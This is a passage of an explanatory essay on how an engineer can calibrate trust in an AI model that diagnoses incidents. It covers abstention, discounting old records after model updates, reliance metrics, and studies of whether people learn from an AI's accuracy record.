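Asking whether there was enough evidence therefore helped even without the fitting. When past incidents provided little evidence, GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and right ones too low. An engineer with a small log can use this step by first asking the model what in the past incidents would let it judge the new one, and then asking how likely the cause is.

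The low error is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 also decided which proposed causes counted as correct. People checked only the answers given 80% to 100% confidence and rated 86% of them clearly or very similar to the official cause, which supports the method where mistakes would do the most harm. The method also probably works best on faults that recur. In the paper's example of justified high confidence, the proposed cause closely paraphrases the official one.

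Later systems warn engineers in other ways, such as Senja and colleagues' evidence labels and Bi and colleagues' option of leaving a case open. *The Abstention Protocol* (2026) describes CoreSec, which diagnoses faults in data centre networks and declines to name a cause when all five configurations are inconclusive. It then blocks any automatic repair and sends the engineers a structured summary. About 60% of these abstentions occurred because several agents couldn't get recent measurements, so the summary can tell engineers which measurements to restore.

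*A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) describes the tradeoff in letting a system decline to answer with two measures: coverage, the share of cases in which the system gives a diagnosis, and risk, the error rate among those diagnoses. Maintenance staff can raise the confidence threshold to lower the risk, but coverage falls too. If the shop's engineer accepted the model's diagnosis only when it named the database as the cause, coverage would be 40% and risk 10% on the raw figures, compared with 100% and 40% if she always accepted it.

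### When the model, the shop or the engineer changes

Zhang and colleagues kept their confidence estimator separate from the models that proposed causes, because those models differ between services and change over time. For the shop's engineer, each new version raises the question of how much of the old record still applies. Suppose an updated model states 90% in ten incidents and is right every time. Starting from the uniform prior, she could treat the old entries in several ways:

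| Old entries (15 of 25 right) | Estimate for the new version |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 92% |
| Counted at one-fifth weight | 82% |
| Counted in full | 70% |

Only the top row would let her skip the test. Ignoring the old entries makes sense if the update is a different model under the same name, and counting them in full makes sense if almost nothing changed. Counting them at one-fifth is a compromise she can't justify precisely, but she discounts them only partly because the new model probably still lacks some of the local knowledge the old one lacked.

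She can learn faster by giving the new version the saved inputs from old incidents. This works only if the inputs don't reveal the fix and the new version hasn't seen the answers elsewhere. A replay can't test how well the model requests live data, because the faults are gone.

The shop changes too, and a record from before a database migration may say little about incidents after it. A simple remedy is to let old entries fade:

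weight of an entry = 0.5^(number of later entries / half-life)

With a half-life of 50 entries, the weights never add up to more than about 73 entries, however long the log becomes. With a half-life of ten, the limit is about 15. A short half-life makes the estimate react quickly to a change, but also makes it fluctuate more by chance. If she knows the date of the migration, it is better to reduce the weight of everything before it than to let all entries fade at the same rate.

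Her skill may also change. In the earlier example with two possible causes, she was right 70% of the time and the model 80%, so the model was right in 63% of their disagreements. If her accuracy rose to 80%, that share would fall to 50%. If her accuracy fell to 60% because she rarely diagnosed incidents alone any more, the share would rise to 73%. She can notice such changes only if she keeps recording her own diagnosis before reading the model's, at least in a random sample of incidents.

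### Measuring how well she uses the advice

The model's accuracy is only half of what the log can show. It also records the engineer's first diagnosis and her final decision, which are enough to calculate two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

- **Relative AI reliance**: of the cases where she began wrong and the model was right, the share in which she switched to the model's answer.
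- **Relative self-reliance**: of the cases where she began right and the model was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would ideally both be 100%. In the earlier set of 100 incidents, the engineer who picked with some skill adopted the model's answer in 18 of the 24 incidents where only the model was right, so her relative AI reliance was 75%. She kept her own answer in 10 of the 14 where only she was right, so her relative self-reliance was 71%. An engineer who always followed the model would have scored 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

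These measures need a large log because they exclude all cases where the two agreed. With a uniform prior, 10 out of 14 gives a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 88%, so even 100 incidents are too few to show whether she keeps her right answers much more often than chance.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used both measures to study a tool with lopsided training data. They asked 46 people in the UK, mostly without medical expertise, to decide from ten symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants gave an answer, saw the tool's advice and could then change their minds. The tool was a conventional prediction program, not a language model, and came in two versions. One had learned from equal numbers of each disease, while about 90% of the other's training cases were dengue. Each participant judged 60 cases with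 each version, and the researchers chose cases so that both were right exactly half the time.

| | Balanced training data | Mostly dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 55% | 12% |
| Relative self-reliance | 58% | 75% |

Participants resisted the biased tool's bad advice more often, but they also rejected nearly all of its good advice. The researchers suggest that participants noticed the bias and stopped listening to the tool.

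Another possible explanation is that the instructions said dengue was very rare in Europe, while the cases came from artificial data in which all three diseases were equally common. The lopsided tool's correct advice was probably dengue much of the time, so participants who took the instructions seriously had a good reason to reject it, though the study counts this as under-reliance.

The researchers were also studying base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common each possibility is. With the lopsided tool, participants gradually chose dengue more often even before they saw its advice, while the balanced tool had the opposite effect. The lopsided tool had apparently biased their own first answers. A model that repeatedly names the payment provider as the cause could affect an engineer in the same way, so even a first diagnosis that she writes down alone may partly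 reflect the model's earlier answers.

### Following too often or in the wrong cases

An engineer can lose accuracy by following the model too often or too rarely, or by following it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two losses. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the model. They compare the person's result with an ideal decision-maker's, and with the best result possible for someone who follows the model equally often.

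The engineer with some skill followed the model in 22 of 38 disagreements and got 84 incidents right.

| | Follows the model | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice every time | 24 of 38 | 94 |
| Best possible with her level of reliance | 22 of 38 | 92 |
| Her actual result | 22 of 38 | 84 |

She lost two incidents because she followed the model slightly too rarely (reliance loss), and eight because she followed it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). Urging her to trust the model more would do little good. She needs a way to tell its good answers from its bad ones, such as a test or a breakdown by type of case. But reaching 94 would require always knowing whether she or the model was right. If the evidence available at the time couldn't always show this, some of the eight losses were unavoidable.

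Guo and colleagues applied the method to earlier experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI program of similar accuracy, and explanations of its answers didn't improve their results. The original researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the program too much. People did follow it too often, but this hurt their results only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

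*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar with more detailed advice. Correct decisions about whether to follow the AI rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the most detailed. People improved because they followed the AI more often, not because they told its good advice from its bad. Across all the displays, they overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. Following the AI more often helps in that situation, but it would do harm with a less accurate system.

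### Whether people learn from outcomes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much people learn from a short record of an AI's accuracy. In their first experiment, 123 students answered science and logic questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers told the model to argue for an assigned answer, correct or incorrect. Depending on the condition, the model was right on all, half or none of the first four questions, and students saw the correct answer after each of these conversations. On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the student.

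| Record on the first four questions | Students persuaded on the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

The students learned from the model's record, but not enough. Most of those who had seen it give four wrong answers still switched to its answer on the fifth question, even though they knew it was often wrong. They were easier to persuade because they were unsure of their own answers, and the researchers estimate that around 40% of all students would have switched by chance.

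A good record also misled people. The model was right on the fifth question only about half the time, whatever its record, so the record, though accurate, didn't help predict whether the model was right on that question. When a model that had been right four times argued for a false answer, it persuaded 96% of students.

Across the experiments, people followed helpful models more often than unhelpful ones only when they saw the correct answers. With this feedback, they followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without it, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which tested how people combine AI recommendations with their own beliefs without feedback, also found no overall sign of learning.

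With enough feedback, people can learn to correct a model's confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI system's confidence in each of 50 answers, asked them whether the answer was right, and then immediately told them whether it was. The table compares the participants' accuracy on the first and last ten answers.

| AI system's confidence | First ten | Last ten |
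|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for overconfidence about as well as they learned to use the undistorted figures. Reversed confidence was much harder, and 44% of the people shown it never really learned the pattern. The task was far easier than learning about a model from incidents, because the confidence figures could in principle identify right answers 97% of the time. All 50 trials also took only about nine minutes, while the shop might need a year to collect 50 incidents.

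Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with this formula:

log-odds of being right = b + w × log-odds of the stated confidence

The log-odds is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Changing b raises or lowers every figure, and a smaller w reduces the effect of differences in stated confidence. People appear to adjust both b and w after each answer, in proportion to how surprised they were.

The shop's 25 entries show that a stated 90% means about 60%, but not what a stated 70% means. By the formula, if the model is too confident by the same amount everywhere (w is 1 and only b changes), 70% means 28%. If its figures are too extreme (b is 0 and only w changes), 70% means 54%. She needs entries at a second level of confidence to tell which is closer.

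People often don't adjust their expectations of an AI system after a single outcome. Biswas and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which 240 people saw whether an AI system was right after each of 30 answers, then used a slider to report how accurate they expected it to be. In 67.3% of cases, their estimate didn't change. Some people may have ignored the result, but others may have changed their minds by too little to move the slider. A spreadsheet records these small changes, which add up over many incidents.

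*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that outcome feedback tended to increase people's reliance on an AI adviser over time but reduced it after a particular bad result. After a wrong diagnosis that kept her up all night, the engineer may want to ignore the model for a month. But that night adds only one wrong answer to her log, which lowers her estimate from 59% to 57%.
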